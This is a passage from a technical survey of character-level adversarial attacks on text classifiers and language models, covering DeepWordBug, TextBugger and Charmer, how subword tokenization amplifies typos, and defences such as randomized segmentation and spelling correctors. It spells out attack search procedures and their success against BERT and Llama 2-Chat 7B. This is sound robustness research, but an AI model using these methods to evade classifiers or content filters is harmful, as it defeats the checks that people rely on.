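Other attacks use only the scores that the classifier returns, with no gradient. This is called a *black-box* setting, as opposed to the *white-box* setting of HotFlip, where the attacker knows the network's parameters. To save queries, these attacks first find the words that matter and then misspell only those.

DeepWordBug, which Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, introduced, offers several ways to score a word. The simplest replaces the word with the unknown-word token and measures how far the classifier's score falls:

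$$s_i = F(x_1,\dots,x_i,\dots,x_n)-F(x_1,\dots,\mathrm{UNK},\dots,x_n).$$

If hiding "triumph" in a review lowers the score for "positive" from 0.98 to 0.70, the word scores 0.28. Two other measures compare the classifier's scores with and without the word, one using only the text up to the word and the other only the text from the word onward. DeepWordBug then puts a random typo in each word, starting with the highest-scoring, until it reaches the edit budget. The number of queries grows only linearly with the length of the text.

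The method never checks whether a particular typo hurts the classifier. This matters little against a word-level classifier, because almost any misspelling turns the word into the unknown-word token (UNK). Gao and colleagues confirmed this on AG-News, where the choice of words affected accuracy more than the kind of typo did.

TextBugger also chooses the typo. In the black-box version, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, rank the sentences of a document by how strongly each supports the predicted label, then rank the words by how much the score falls when they delete each one. For every word in that order they create five candidates:

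- the word with a space inside it
- the word without one of its inner letters
- the word with two inner letters swapped
- the word with one character replaced by a keyboard neighbour or a lookalike
- a different word with a similar meaning

For each word it changes, TextBugger keeps the candidate edit that lowers the classifier's confidence most. The search stops when the label changes, or when an automatic similarity score between the original and edited texts falls below 0.8. One of the candidates replaces the whole word with a similar one, so TextBugger's results don't measure character edits alone.

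Both methods assume that if removing a word affects the classifier's output, misspelling it will too. This may not hold for a subword classifier, because the effect of a typo depends on the tokens the misspelling splits into.

### Trying every single edit

Pruthi and colleagues dropped the scoring step and tried every allowed edit, which is practical for one edit because their rules permit so few. To find a second edit, they kept the most harmful first one and searched the remaining words. The computation for this search grows in proportion to the length of the text, while that of trying all combinations of $m$ edits grows with the $m$-th power of the length.

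This search produced the 2019 film-review results given earlier, in which BERT's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 45.8% with one edit and 24.6% with two. On 200 sentence pairs from MRPC, BERT's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 60.0% with one edit and 31.0% with two.

A *greedy* search always keeps the best edit so far, so it can miss pairs of edits that work only together. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.90 probability of being positive. Edit A lowers this to 0.60, while edits B and C on their own lower it to 0.80 and 0.85. The search keeps A, and if no second edit after A takes the probability below 0.50, it reports failure, even if B and C together would have lowered it to 0.40.

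### Charmer: searching positions, then characters

Charmer, the 2024 method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, is also greedy but searches the whole edit ball. Trying all characters in all positions is expensive for long texts, so it first narrows down the positions. Its loss is the score of the strongest wrong label minus the score of the correct label $y$:

$$\ell(x')=\max_{c\neq y} f_c(x')-f_y(x').$$

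The highest wrong-label score minus the correct label's score is negative while the classifier is right, and becomes zero or positive when a wrong label's score matches or exceeds the correct one's. The algorithm takes a text $x$, a budget of $k$ edits, an alphabet, and a number of positions $n$, normally 20.

1. Start with $x'=x$.
2. Put a marker in every gap of $x'$, including both ends. A text of 106 characters then has 213 positions.
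3. At each position in turn, write a space as a test character, remove the remaining markers, and compute the loss. If the position already holds a space, delete it instead.
4. Keep the $n$ positions with the highest losses.
5. At each of these positions, try every character in the alphabet and also the marker, which deletes whatever is there. Compute the loss of every resulting text.
6. Make the text with the highest loss the new $x'$. If the classifier now gives it a wrong label, stop and return it.
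7. Otherwise go back to step 2, unless the attack has already made $k$ edits. In that case it has failed.

For the average SST-2 sentence and the 27-character alphabet, one round requires classifying 213 texts in step 3 and 560 in step 5, whereas trying all single edits would require classifying 5,964. Ten rounds take fewer than 8,000 classifications. Repeating step 3 in every round matters because an edit can change which positions are important.

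Abad Rocamora and colleagues chose 20 positions after testing from 1 to 70 on SST-2 with a single edit. More positions always raised the success rate, but the gain beyond 20 was too small to justify the extra time. Random positions gave a much lower success rate at every number tested, so using the test character does identify the positions that matter.

Charmer was compared with earlier attacks on a BERT classifier and was allowed up to 10 edits on SST-2 and 20 on AG-News. The Charmer-Fast version keeps only one position per round.

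| Attack on BERT | SST-2 success (%) | SST-2 edits | AG-News success (%) | AG-News edits | AG-News seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 81.4 | 3.74 | 60.5 | 11.75 | 0.8 |
| TextBugger | 68.5 | 5.97 | 50.9 | 19.79 | 1.5 |
| Search of Pruthi and colleagues | 90.9 | 2.22 | 90.0 | 6.25 | 49.5 |
| Charmer-Fast | 100.0 | 1.74 | 95.9 | 4.85 | 3.1 |
| Charmer | 100.0 | 1.47 | 98.5 | 3.68 | 8.7 |

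The edit counts are average Levenshtein distances. Comparing them can mislead when success rates differ, because an attack that fails on the hard texts can have a low average. On RTE, the search of Pruthi and colleagues averaged 1.18 edits and succeeded on 62.2% of texts, while Charmer averaged 1.55 edits and succeeded on 97.0%.

Part of Charmer's advantage comes from its larger set of edits, since the search of Pruthi and colleagues allows only edits that follow restricted typo rules. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues applied such rules to Charmer on the same undefended BERT, its success rate on SST-2 fell only to 96.7%, and the average distance rose to 1.86. The restrictions therefore make little difference for an undefended classifier, but they matter a great deal when a defence relies on them.

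A 100% success rate within ten edits means that attack accuracy is zero at that budget. With a budget of one edit, Charmer succeeded on 64.0% of the reviews that BERT had classified correctly, which leaves an attack accuracy of about 33%. Some successes may come from edits that change the correct label, such as "not good" becoming "now good". The automatic similarity score reported with the results, which averages 0.90 on SST-2, does not reliably catch such cases.

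The attack also works on a language model that generates text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues put each example between two instructions, asked Meta's Llama 2-Chat 7B for the label, and used the probability of each possible label as the next token in place of a classifier's scores. Because querying the model is slow, they used Charmer-Fast and added a step that finds the most important tokens first. The attack succeeded on 95.5% of SST-2 reviews with 2.55 edits on average, on 93.5% of QNLI examples with 2.40, and on 97.1% of RTE examples with 1.68. DeepWordBug succeeded on only about half the examples in each task.

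Llama 2-Chat 7B has about 60 times as many parameters as BERT. On SST-2 the fast attack needed 2.55 edits for Llama and 1.74 for BERT, so the larger model was somewhat harder to fool, but an attacker with ten edits still nearly always succeeded. Przybyła and colleagues tested misinformation classifiers and found larger models more vulnerable, with attacks up to 27% more successful on Google's Gemma than on BERT.

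### Random typos and searched typos

Several of these studies also made the same kinds of edits without searching for harmful ones. The results differ enormously.

| Study | Classifiers | Measure | Random choice | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Word-level LSTM, 8 datasets | Share of accuracy lost with 30 edits | 6.8% | 68.1% |
| Gao and colleagues | Character-level network, 8 datasets | Share of accuracy lost with 30 edits | 11.0% | 48.6% |
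| Li and colleagues | Three small models, 2 sets of film reviews | Attack success rate | 0.8–2.7% | 80.2–95.2% |

In Li and colleagues' tests, the random method changed 10% of the words and the search changed 4.2% to 10.2%, so the number of altered words does not explain the gap in success rates. They also tried two attacks that follow the gradient in the space of word vectors and then pick the nearest real word. These succeeded on 24% to 41% of texts, well above the random method and well below the search.

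The first row of the table contains a puzzling result. On AG-News, 30 random edits lowered the word-level classifier's accuracy only from 90.5% to 89.3%. AG-News articles average about 41 words, so the edits should have hidden roughly three quarters of the words, including most of the important ones. On spam emails, which average 190 words, 30 random edits lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 67.8%. The averages in the table may therefore overstate the gap for this classifier.

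Some gap between the results of random and exhaustive testing is to be expected. Suppose 60 of a review's 6,000 one-edit versions fool the classifier. A random edit finds one of them 1% of the time, while an exhaustive search always does. Random testing estimates how common harmful edits are, whereas exhaustive search determines whether any exist. Keeping the worst of many random edits approximates an exhaustive search. In this example, 100 draws find a harmful edit 63% of the time, and 500 draws find one more than 99% of the time.

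Ebrahimi and colleagues found that HotFlip succeeded more often than an attacker of this intermediate kind, who queries the classifier with random character changes and builds on the ones that help.

### Current language models

Recent tests of language models mostly use random typos. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) covers 41 models with downloadable parameters. Without training on the task, the models had to identify what the user wanted in each of 500 short requests from the MASSIVE dataset. The study then randomly substituted, inserted and deleted characters in the requests.

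Among the 28 models that classified more than 30% of the clean requests correctly, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 1.3 percentage points of accuracy and the others lost between 6.9 and 26. Typos lowered accuracy more than any other alteration in the study. Converting the text to lowercase had no measurable effect, and swapping neighbouring words at random lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on average.

The study drew its typos only once, and 1.3 points is six or seven requests out of 500. Another draw could change how the models rank, though probably not the finding that most of them lose accuracy.

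*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) compares random typos that follow the keyboard layout with typos made by the same operations without regard to the layout. The models were not equally robust to the two kinds, so a result on one does not carry over directly to the other.

Sperduti and Moreo, reviewing earlier tests, report that GPT-4 resisted misspellings best among the models tested and came close to human ability. But the experiments on BERT have shown that good results on random misspellings are a poor guide to the worst case.

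*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) comes closer to a test that searches for the worst edit. It applies HotFlip to decoder-only language models, which write text one token at a time, and compares the result with random substitutions at the same positions. But these edits replace whole tokens, not letters, and the study examines how a disturbance spreads through the model's internal computation.

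No worst-case test of character edits on a language model released in 2025 or 2026 was found for this report, although one may exist. The best evidence is still the 2024 experiment on Llama 2-Chat 7B and similar results from the same authors on Vicuna 7B, a chat model of the same generation. It is therefore unknown how much newer models have narrowed the gap between random and searched typos.

Cost is one likely reason for the lack of tests. If a new model needed as few edits as BERT did on SST-2, running the full version of Charmer on 1,000 reviews would take about 1.1 million classifications, and a researcher testing a commercial model would pay for each one. The provider also may not reveal the label probabilities that the attack uses to compute its loss.

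## How subword tokenization amplifies a small edit

Charmer and similar attacks edit letters, but BERT and most language models receive subword tokens. Changing one letter can change several tokens, which helps explain why these attacks need so few edits.

### Longest match in WordPiece

BERT's tokenizer, WordPiece, splits text at spaces and punctuation marks and then cuts each word from left to right:

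1. It finds the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the word and makes that the first token.
2. It finds the longest entry that matches the start of what remains. Only entries for continuing a word count here, and these begin with "##".
3. It repeats step 2 until no letters remain.

"Nature" has its own entry in BERT's vocabulary, so it becomes a single token. *Noisy Text Data* (2020) shows that "natuee", which is one substitution away, becomes three. The vocabulary has no entry for "natuee", "natue" or "natu", so the first token is "nat". The longest match in the remaining "uee" is "##ue", which leaves "##e" as the third token.

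Some typos do less damage because the extra letter comes at the end of the word, after the tokenizer has already matched the usual pieces. *Adv-BERT* (2020), a study of how misspellings affect BERT, shows that "robustness" is split into "robust" and "##ness", while "robustnesss" is split into the same two tokens followed by "##s".

### Pair merging in BPE

Most current language models use *byte-pair encoding* (BPE), which *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes. To build the vocabulary, a program splits a large body of text into bytes, which serve as the first tokens (an English letter takes one byte). It finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often, merges that pair into a new token, and adds the new token to the vocabulary. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size. To encode new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and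 applies the same merges in the same order.

The table shows an invented tokenizer with four merges, applied to "movie" and to two typos.

| Merge | movie | moviie | mvoie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | m, o, v, i, e | m, o, v, i, i, e | m, v, o, i, e |
| i + e | m, o, v, ie | m, o, v, i, ie | m, v, o, ie |
| m + o | mo, v, ie | mo, v, i, ie | m, v, o, ie |
| v + ie | mo, vie | mo, v, i, ie | m, v, o, ie |
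| mo + vie | movie | mo, v, i, ie | m, v, o, ie |

The extra "i" in "moviie" separates "v" from "ie", which prevents the third merge. The fourth merge needs the result of the third, so it fails too. A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges and would probably produce longer pieces, but its later merges depend on earlier ones in the same way.

An edit can also change tokens that come before it. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("day count") with a spacing error. Llama 3.2's tokenizer splits it into "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı", so "gün" is no longer encoded as its usual token, even though its letters are unchanged.

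Frequent typos may not be split into pieces. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that a tokenizer built from web text with many examples of "teh" is more likely to have a token for it than one built from edited text. The network can then learn a vector for "teh" directly, but an attacker can choose a rarer misspelling.

Subword tokenizers also split some correctly spelled words into pieces that don't match their stems and suffixes. *Mind Your Inflections!* (2020) built tokenizers with 20,000 entries and found that BPE cut "climbs" into "clim" and "bs", and "tumbled" into "t" and "umbled". WordPiece cut "climbs" into "climb" and "s", but "tumbled" into "tum" and "bled".

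*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) measured how much noise changes the token sequence, using the Levenshtein distance in tokens divided by the length of the clean sequence. At a noise rate of 10%, this ratio was 0.66 to 0.86 for character noise across five tokenizer families, compared with 0.09 to 0.11 for word noise.

The ratio of 6 to 10 between these figures probably overstates the effect of tokenization. If the rate means a tenth of the characters in one case and a tenth of the words in the other, character noise also damages far more words. Changing each letter with probability 0.1 damages about 41% of five-letter words. Dividing by the share of damaged words gives roughly 1.6 to 2.1 token edits per damaged word for character noise and about 1 for word noise.

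### Vectors of unrelated pieces

When "nature" becomes "natuee", the vectors for "nat", "##ue" and "##e" replace the vector that the network learned for "nature". *Noisy Text Data* notes that "nat" has its own meaning, a supporter of political independence. Later layers may still recover the intended word from the rest of the sentence, but they start from pieces that mostly appeared in other words during training.

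The learned vectors give little help with spelling. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, examined the input vectors of six language models with 135 million to 671 billion parameters. The nearest neighbours of "run" were other printed forms of the same word, such as "Run" or "run" with a space in front, and did not include "running", "runner" or "ran". Common variants evidently end up close together, but a rare misspelling has no vector of its own and is represented by the vectors of its pieces.

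*SuTRA* (Rathore, Gole and colleagues, 2026) measured how many subword tokens survive a small change to a word in Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati. The researchers altered 10,000 words in each language, with typos and with changed endings, and divided the number of tokens that the old and new segmentations share by the number that appear in either. BPE scored 0.39 in Hindi, 0.31 in Marathi and 0.32 in Gujarati. MorphTok, a tokenizer that cuts words into much smaller pieces, scored about 0.8 in all three. Smaller pieces leave more of the word unchanged, but they also increase the number of tokens in the text.

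### A different number of tokens

Typos also lengthen the input. In the typo experiment described earlier, Tang and colleagues found that BERT's average input grew by 29.8% on SST-2 and 29.1% on MNLI at a typo rate of 40%. Each extra token shifts the later ones to new positions, and BERT adds a learned vector for each position, so one split word near the start of a review changes the input vector of every token after it.

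Typos that change the number of tokens are a serious problem for training against the worst typo. A classifier's input is a table of numbers with one row per token. For images, this kind of training moves the numbers in such a table along the gradient, but changing the numbers cannot produce a typo that adds two rows. Interval bounds, a type of proof method, track a range for every number in the table, so they also need a fixed number of rows.

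Retokenization is a smaller problem for attacks than for proofs of robustness. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) presents an attack that uses gradients to choose replacement subwords, then writes out the result as text. The tokenizer split 31.2% of the words into different pieces from the ones the attack chose, but this caused only 3% of attacks to fail. An attacker needs just one text that works, so an inaccurate gradient does little harm, whereas a proof has to cover the exact tokens that the classifier will receive.

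### More distinct inputs for the attacker

Even a typo that leaves the number of tokens unchanged gives the attacker a new input to try. Pruthi and colleagues gave this as the reason why classifiers that split text into units smaller than words did worse in their comparison. One chosen edit reduced the word-level classifier's accuracy by 26% of its starting value, the character-level classifier's by 54% and BERT's by 49%. Their sensitivity metric measures the share of distinct inputs that the attacker can still produce.

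Splitting the results by operation gives a more direct test of the explanation. A long word has far more possible insertions than swaps. If the number of distinct inputs matters, insertions should hurt character and subword classifiers much more than swaps do, but make little difference to a word-level classifier. Accuracy after the most damaging edit of each kind was:

| Input | Swap | Deletion | Keyboard slip | Insertion | Gap between swap and insertion |
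|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 64.3 | 63.7 | 60.2 | 60.0 | 4.3 |
| Words and characters | 63.9 | 62.8 | 58.4 | 57.8 | 6.1 |
| Characters | 53.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 33.8 | 19.8 |
| Subword tokens (BERT) | 64.1 | 59.2 | 54.3 | 46.2 | 17.9 |

The kind of edit makes little difference for the word-level classifier, since even a swap turns the word into UNK. The gap between kinds of edit is more than four times as large for the character-level and subword classifiers. The word-level and character-level classifiers are both BiLSTMs, so architecture can't explain why their gaps differ.

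The drawback of this protection is that the word-level classifier gets no information from the letters of a misspelled word. A second edit can hide another informative word.

### Smaller units under random typos

Several studies have found that models with smaller input units are more robust to typos, which seems to contradict these results, but most of those studies used random or naturally occurring errors.

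In the most controlled comparison, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 language models of about a billion parameters with the same architecture and mixture of training text, varying only the tokenizer. They took 40 simple questions, had native speakers translate them into four other languages, and altered the wording by hand. Each figure below is the share of its original accuracy that a model lost. "Noise" covers typos, scanning errors, misplaced spaces and lookalike characters.

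| Tokenizer | English spelling and grammar errors | English noise | Noise in other languages | Average over all alterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 (single bytes) | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| TokenMonster | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 (BPE) | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Multilingual BERT (WordPiece) | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 (BPE) | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

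The byte-level model lost the least performance on English spelling and grammar errors, but was close to average on English noise. It saw less training text than the other models because each was trained on 100 billion tokens. That is about 100 gigabytes of text when every token is one byte, and 471 gigabytes with the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 2.

TokenMonster has the best average, although its 32,000 tokens came only from English text. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect it does well because it limits how many token sequences can represent the same word. Many tokenizers use different tokens for "hello" with and without a leading space, while TokenMonster uses one for both. If the researchers are right, the number of distinct inputs matters under ordinary noise as well as under attack. They acknowledge that the tokenizers differ in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

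Model size made little difference overall. Models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, all using Llama 3.2's tokenizer, lost 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22 on average. The exception was noise, where the larger models did better.

In *KOMBO*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2024) compared input units for Korean, where each written character is a syllable made of two or three letters called *jamo*. They trained BERT-sized models on different units and added typos to a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They also built a model, KOMBO, that reads jamo and combines them into syllables inside the network. The table shows how many accuracy points each model lost at a typo rate of 40%.

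| Input unit | Accuracy without typos | Insertion | Substitution | Swap | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subword tokens | 73.3 | 9.9 | 11.5 | 18.5 | 17.9 |
| Syllable characters | 72.6 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| Jamo | 64.7 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| Jamo combined into syllables (KOMBO) | 73.8 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 19.2 | 18.8 |

Smaller units clearly helped against insertions and substitutions. Against swaps and deletions, syllables did about as well as subwords, and KOMBO did slightly worse. The plain jamo model lost fewer points, but it started almost nine points lower and ended with the lowest accuracy of the four models on both kinds of typo.

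### Why random and worst-case tests disagree

Small units can reduce the proportion of typos that cause an error while increasing the number of different typos an attacker can try. This can change how two classifiers rank, as in an invented example where both correctly label the same 100 reviews. Each review has one important word like "miserable", which has 389 possible single typos under the rules of Jones and colleagues.

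- For the word-level classifier, all 389 typos become UNK. Hiding the word changes the label of 20 reviews, whichever typo the attacker picks.
- For the character-level classifier, 50 of the reviews each have 4 typos that change the label. The other 385 do nothing.

When every review has a typo in its important word, the word-level classifier gets 80% of reviews right whether the typo is random or the worst possible. The character-level classifier gets about 99.5% right with random typos but 50% with the worst ones. The two studies of random noise and the study by Pruthi and colleagues can therefore all be correct.

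*Adv-BERT* tested random and targeted typos on one BERT classifier, which had an accuracy of 92.9% on unaltered SST reviews. One random typo lowered accuracy to 86.1%. A typo placed where the gradient was largest lowered it to 69.0%, while one placed where the gradient was smallest left it at 91.7%. The effect depends heavily on which word is changed, and random typos often land on unimportant words.

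The gradient method stopped working well as the number of typos grew. Accuracy under this method stayed at 53.0% from seven typos onward, while ten random typos lowered accuracy to 39.3%. If both methods could make the same typos, the gradient method missed many harmful ones, and its 53.0% is a loose upper bound on robust accuracy.

### Reading characters, bytes or pictures of text

Changing BERT's tokenizer after training does not solve the problem. *Noisy Text Data* replaced WordPiece with a tokenizer that splits only at spaces, and then with one that cuts words into short runs of letters. Both replacements lowered performance further, because BERT's vocabulary contains few of the resulting pieces. A different input unit generally has to be built into the model from the start.

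*CharacterBERT* (2020) computes one vector for each word from its characters, so a typo inside a word does not add tokens. On a medical task, it scored less than one point higher than a comparable BERT on clean text and about five points higher when 40% of the test words had random typos.

*Char2Subword* (2020) also builds vectors from characters. On Spanish-English sentiment analysis, the DeepWordBug attack lowered a multilingual BERT's score from 56.1% to 39.3%. With the character-based vectors, the score fell from 57.7% to 45.3%, a loss of 12.4 points instead of 16.8. Most of the successful attacks on the ordinary model hit names, which its tokenizer splits into many pieces. The result is encouraging but limited, since DeepWordBug chooses which words to misspell but edits them at random.

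Two models from 2022 replace subword tokens, CANINE with Unicode characters and ByT5 with raw bytes. Shravan points out that this makes inputs much longer, since a sentence of 200 tokens may become 1,000 bytes. Later designs reduce the added computation by grouping bytes inside the network. The Byte Latent Transformer of 2024, for example, chooses the groups according to how predictable the next byte is.

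*One Byte, One Token* (2026) converts an existing language model with 27 billion parameters to read and write bytes. The model's accuracy on a set of Chinese character tasks rose from 54.4% to 64.0%, but the gain was only 1.3 points when the model could reason before answering. Conversion also made its outputs two to four times as long, measured in units, and lost some of its knowledge about Chinese characters, such as their pronunciation and number of strokes. These tasks test whether a model can operate on spelling when asked to, which is a different skill from ignoring a misspelling.

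Byte input removes only some of the attacker's advantages. A single-character substitution in an English word changes only one byte, whereas BERT might have received three unfamiliar tokens. But each misspelling is still a distinct input. The evidence from worst-case tests is discouraging, though it comes from two small, older networks, the BiLSTM in Pruthi and colleagues' study and the character-level news classifier in the HotFlip experiments.

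Models that read text as images also avoid the growth in length. Tang and colleagues found that random typos shortened the input of PIXEL-base, one such model, by about 1%. At a 40% typo rate, PIXEL-base lost 3.5% of its clean accuracy on SST-2 and 7.2% on MNLI, while BERT lost 20.4% and 23.7%.

### Varying the segmentation during training

Another approach keeps the subword vocabulary and trains the network on unusual segmentations. If a BPE vocabulary contains "revolution", "re", "v", "ol" and "ution", the tokenizer always encodes the word as the single token "revolution". A model with ordinary training therefore never sees the same word split into "re", "v", "ol" and "ution".

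BPE-dropout (2020) skips some merges at random so that the same word appears in several segmentations. StochasTok (2026) starts with the usual tokens, picks one at random, splits it into two smaller vocabulary entries and repeats. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) found that StochasTok favours some segmentations over others and cannot produce some at all. Because it splits tokens only into pairs, it cannot split "revolution" into "re", "vol" and "ution" if neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary. They designed two alternatives that sample more evenly. One, Uniform-K, chooses uniformly among all segmentations of the whole text that are a given number of token edits away from the usual one.

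After ordinary fine-tuning on questions about the letters in words, a Llama model with a billion parameters answered 94.0% correctly, but its accuracy dropped by 29.8 points when the test questions were randomly segmented. Fine-tuning with StochasTok reduced the drop to 11.7 points when it made one split for every ten tokens, and to 0.5 points with one for every two. Uniform-K reduced it to 4.8 and 0.6 points. Accuracy on normally segmented questions stayed about the same.

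A greedy search for the most harmful segmentation reduced the ordinary model's accuracy from 94% to 6.1%, while the model fine-tuned with Uniform-K still got 69.6% right. The gap between the two models was much larger than under random segmentation. Because a greedy search can miss the most harmful segmentation, the worst-case accuracy of either model may be lower still.

Steger and colleagues support the experiments with a bound for a network with one layer. If two segmentations of a text are at most $k$ token edits apart, the output can differ by at most

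$$\gamma=\sqrt{2}\,\|W\|\left(\frac{d}{d-1}\right)^{2}C_1C_2\,\sqrt{k},$$

where $W$ contains the token vectors, $d$ is their length, and $C_1C_2$ reflects how strongly the network's attention mechanism reacts to changes. The bound holds for a model with any kind of training, so randomised segmentation can improve it only by making the constants smaller. The authors did find that the internal vectors for different segmentations of the same token lay closer together after randomised training.

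These attacks change the segmentation but not the text. Someone who can only type into a text box can't choose how the tokenizer splits a correctly spelled word, so the attack that reduced accuracy to 6.1% requires direct control over the tokens. A typo gives the attacker some influence over the segmentation, but it also changes the letters, so training on different segmentations of "nature" does not expose the model to "nat", "##ue", "##e".

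### Vectors computed from bytes

Shravan keeps the tokenizer and replaces the table of learned vectors. A fixed formula records each token's bytes and their positions, and one learned matrix converts this record into a vector. Tokens with similar spellings therefore start with similar vectors, which should reduce the damage from a typo.

Shravan compared two versions of a 124-million-parameter model, one with byte-based vectors and one with learned vectors, on 110 prompts with and without a single-character typo. The most likely next token stayed the same for 55.5% of the prompts with the byte-based vectors and 47.3% with the learned ones, a difference of nine prompts. Even the byte-based version changed its prediction on almost half of the prompts. It also gives similar vectors to words with similar spellings but different meanings, such as "nation" and "notion", so later layers have to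 separate them.

The method can't fully repair a broken word either. Letter positions restart in each token, so if a typo turns "nature" into the tokens "nat", "ue" and "e", only the letters in "nat" keep their original positions.

### Instruction-tuned models and unusual segmentations

Zheng and colleagues tested whether language models can handle unusual segmentations without special training. They gave three instruction-tuned models correctly spelled text from 20 benchmarks, split either randomly into smaller tokens than usual or into single characters. The table shows the share of normal performance that each model kept.

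| Model | Random segmentation | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models with the better ordinary scores also kept more of their performance. Finer segmentations generally did more harm.

Base models, which have no instruction training, gave very different results. When Zheng and colleagues asked them to continue from single-character input, the models wrote text like "I aam glade tio hear". At most 31.7% of the words they produced were on a list of common English words. In further experiments, the researchers traced the improvement to supervised fine-tuning on instructions and responses. The improvement depended on a template that separates the two. Without the template, the share of common words fell from 78.6% to about 7%.

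Two small tests on Llama 3.1 suggest an explanation. When asked to repeat an unusually segmented word and correct any typos, the base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 92.0%. In the other test, the models had to pick the misspelled word from a pair in which one word had a real typo and the other was spelled correctly but segmented unusually. The base model scored 48.2% and the instruction-tuned model 55.8%, about the same as guessing. Both models could recover the word, but neither could tell unusual segmentation from a misspelling. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the base model copies apparent errors in its input, while the instruction-tuned model has learned to reply in fluent text however the request is written.

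This suggests that a classifier built on a base model might handle typos better than the garbled text implies, since assigning a label involves no imitation. It also suggests that unfamiliar tokens are only part of the problem, because large models can often reconstruct a word from its pieces.

But the pieces in these tests always spelled the right word. "Re", "v", "ol" and "ution" contain every letter of "revolution" in order, whereas a typo removes or changes some of the evidence for the intended word and may point to a different one. Zheng and colleagues also sampled segmentations at random, and Steger and colleagues' results show that a deliberately chosen segmentation can be much worse.

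Direct tests with typos show smaller losses. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* found that English had one of the smallest relative drops in all three model families, and that German and French also held up fairly well. Arabic, Hindi and Bengali tended to lose more. Gemma models lost 11.9% in Russian, which has plenty of training text. Robustness in English may therefore depend a good deal on how much English text, typos included, these models saw in training.

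Searched typos can still defeat an instruction-tuned model, as the 2024 Charmer experiment on Llama 2-Chat 7B showed.

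## Spelling correction placed before the classifier

A misspelling causes errors once it reaches the tokenizer, so one defence is to correct the spelling first. A typo corrector predicts the intended word at each position and passes the corrected text to the classifier. Pruthi and colleagues point out that one corrector can serve several classifiers. It also needs no labelled examples, because anyone can make training pairs by adding typos to correct sentences.

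### The noisy channel

The classic corrector treats a typo as a correct word that has passed through a *noisy channel*, such as a careless typist. For a string $t$ in a sentence with other words $c$, it chooses the word

$$\hat{w}=\arg\max_{w}\;P(w\mid c)\,P(t\mid w).$$

The first factor measures how well the word fits the sentence, and the second how often people type $t$ when they mean $w$. Both factors are necessary. In "This is an esay about my favorite sport", "easy" is one swap away and "essay" is one missing letter away, so spelling alone barely helps to choose between them. *A Neural Grammatical Error Correction System Built On Better Pre-training* (2019) reports that the spell checker hunspell, which works word by word, always suggests "easy" first. The paper's system uses a neural language model to score each of hunspell's suggestions in the full sentence and choose among them.

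### The semi-character network

Neural correctors learn both factors at once. Sakaguchi and colleagues designed theirs to imitate the way people read scrambled words. It describes the $n$-th word of a sentence by a vector with three parts,

$$x_n=\begin{bmatrix} b_n\\ i_n\\ e_n\end{bmatrix},$$

where $b_n$ is a one-hot vector for the first character, $e_n$ is a one-hot vector for the last, and $i_n$ counts the interior characters without recording their order. With 76 characters in the alphabet, the vector has 228 entries, nearly all of them zero. This is how it encodes "beautiful" and four typos:

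| String | First | Interior counts | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| beautiful | b | a1 e1 f1 i1 t1 u2 | l |
| beuatiful (swap) | b | a1 e1 f1 i1 t1 u2 | l |
| beauxtiful (insertion) | b | a1 e1 f1 i1 t1 u2 x1 | l |
| beutiful (deletion) | b | e1 f1 i1 t1 u2 | l |
| beaytiful (substitution) | b | a1 e1 f1 i1 t1 u1 y1 | l |

The swap gives the same vector as the correct spelling, so the network cannot distinguish the two. An insertion adds 1 to one of the counts, a deletion subtracts 1, and a substitution does both, so these edits still change the input.

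Ignoring letter order also merges many of the other typos. Under the rules of Jones and colleagues, "beautiful" has 389 single typos: 201 insertions, 7 deletions, 175 substitutions and 6 swaps. An inserted letter changes the vector in the same way wherever it is placed, so the 201 insertions produce only 26 different vectors. The deletions produce 6 and the substitutions 150, while the swaps leave the vector unchanged. The attacker's 389 strings therefore reach the network as 182 altered vectors.

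A recurrent network then processes the vectors in order, carrying a summary of the earlier words forward. At each position it assigns a probability to every word in a vocabulary of 10,000, and the most probable word becomes the output. Sakaguchi and colleagues trained the network on newspaper text with one type of noise in every word longer than three letters, and compared its accuracy with that of other correctors:

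| Corrector | Interior shuffled (%) | Letter deleted (%) | Letter inserted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-character network | 98.96 | 85.74 | 96.70 |
| Enchant, an open-source spell checker | 57.15 | 37.01 | 88.54 |
| Character-level convolutional network | 17.17 | 21.30 | 35.00 |

Deletions are the hardest because they remove information, as when "place" becomes "pace".

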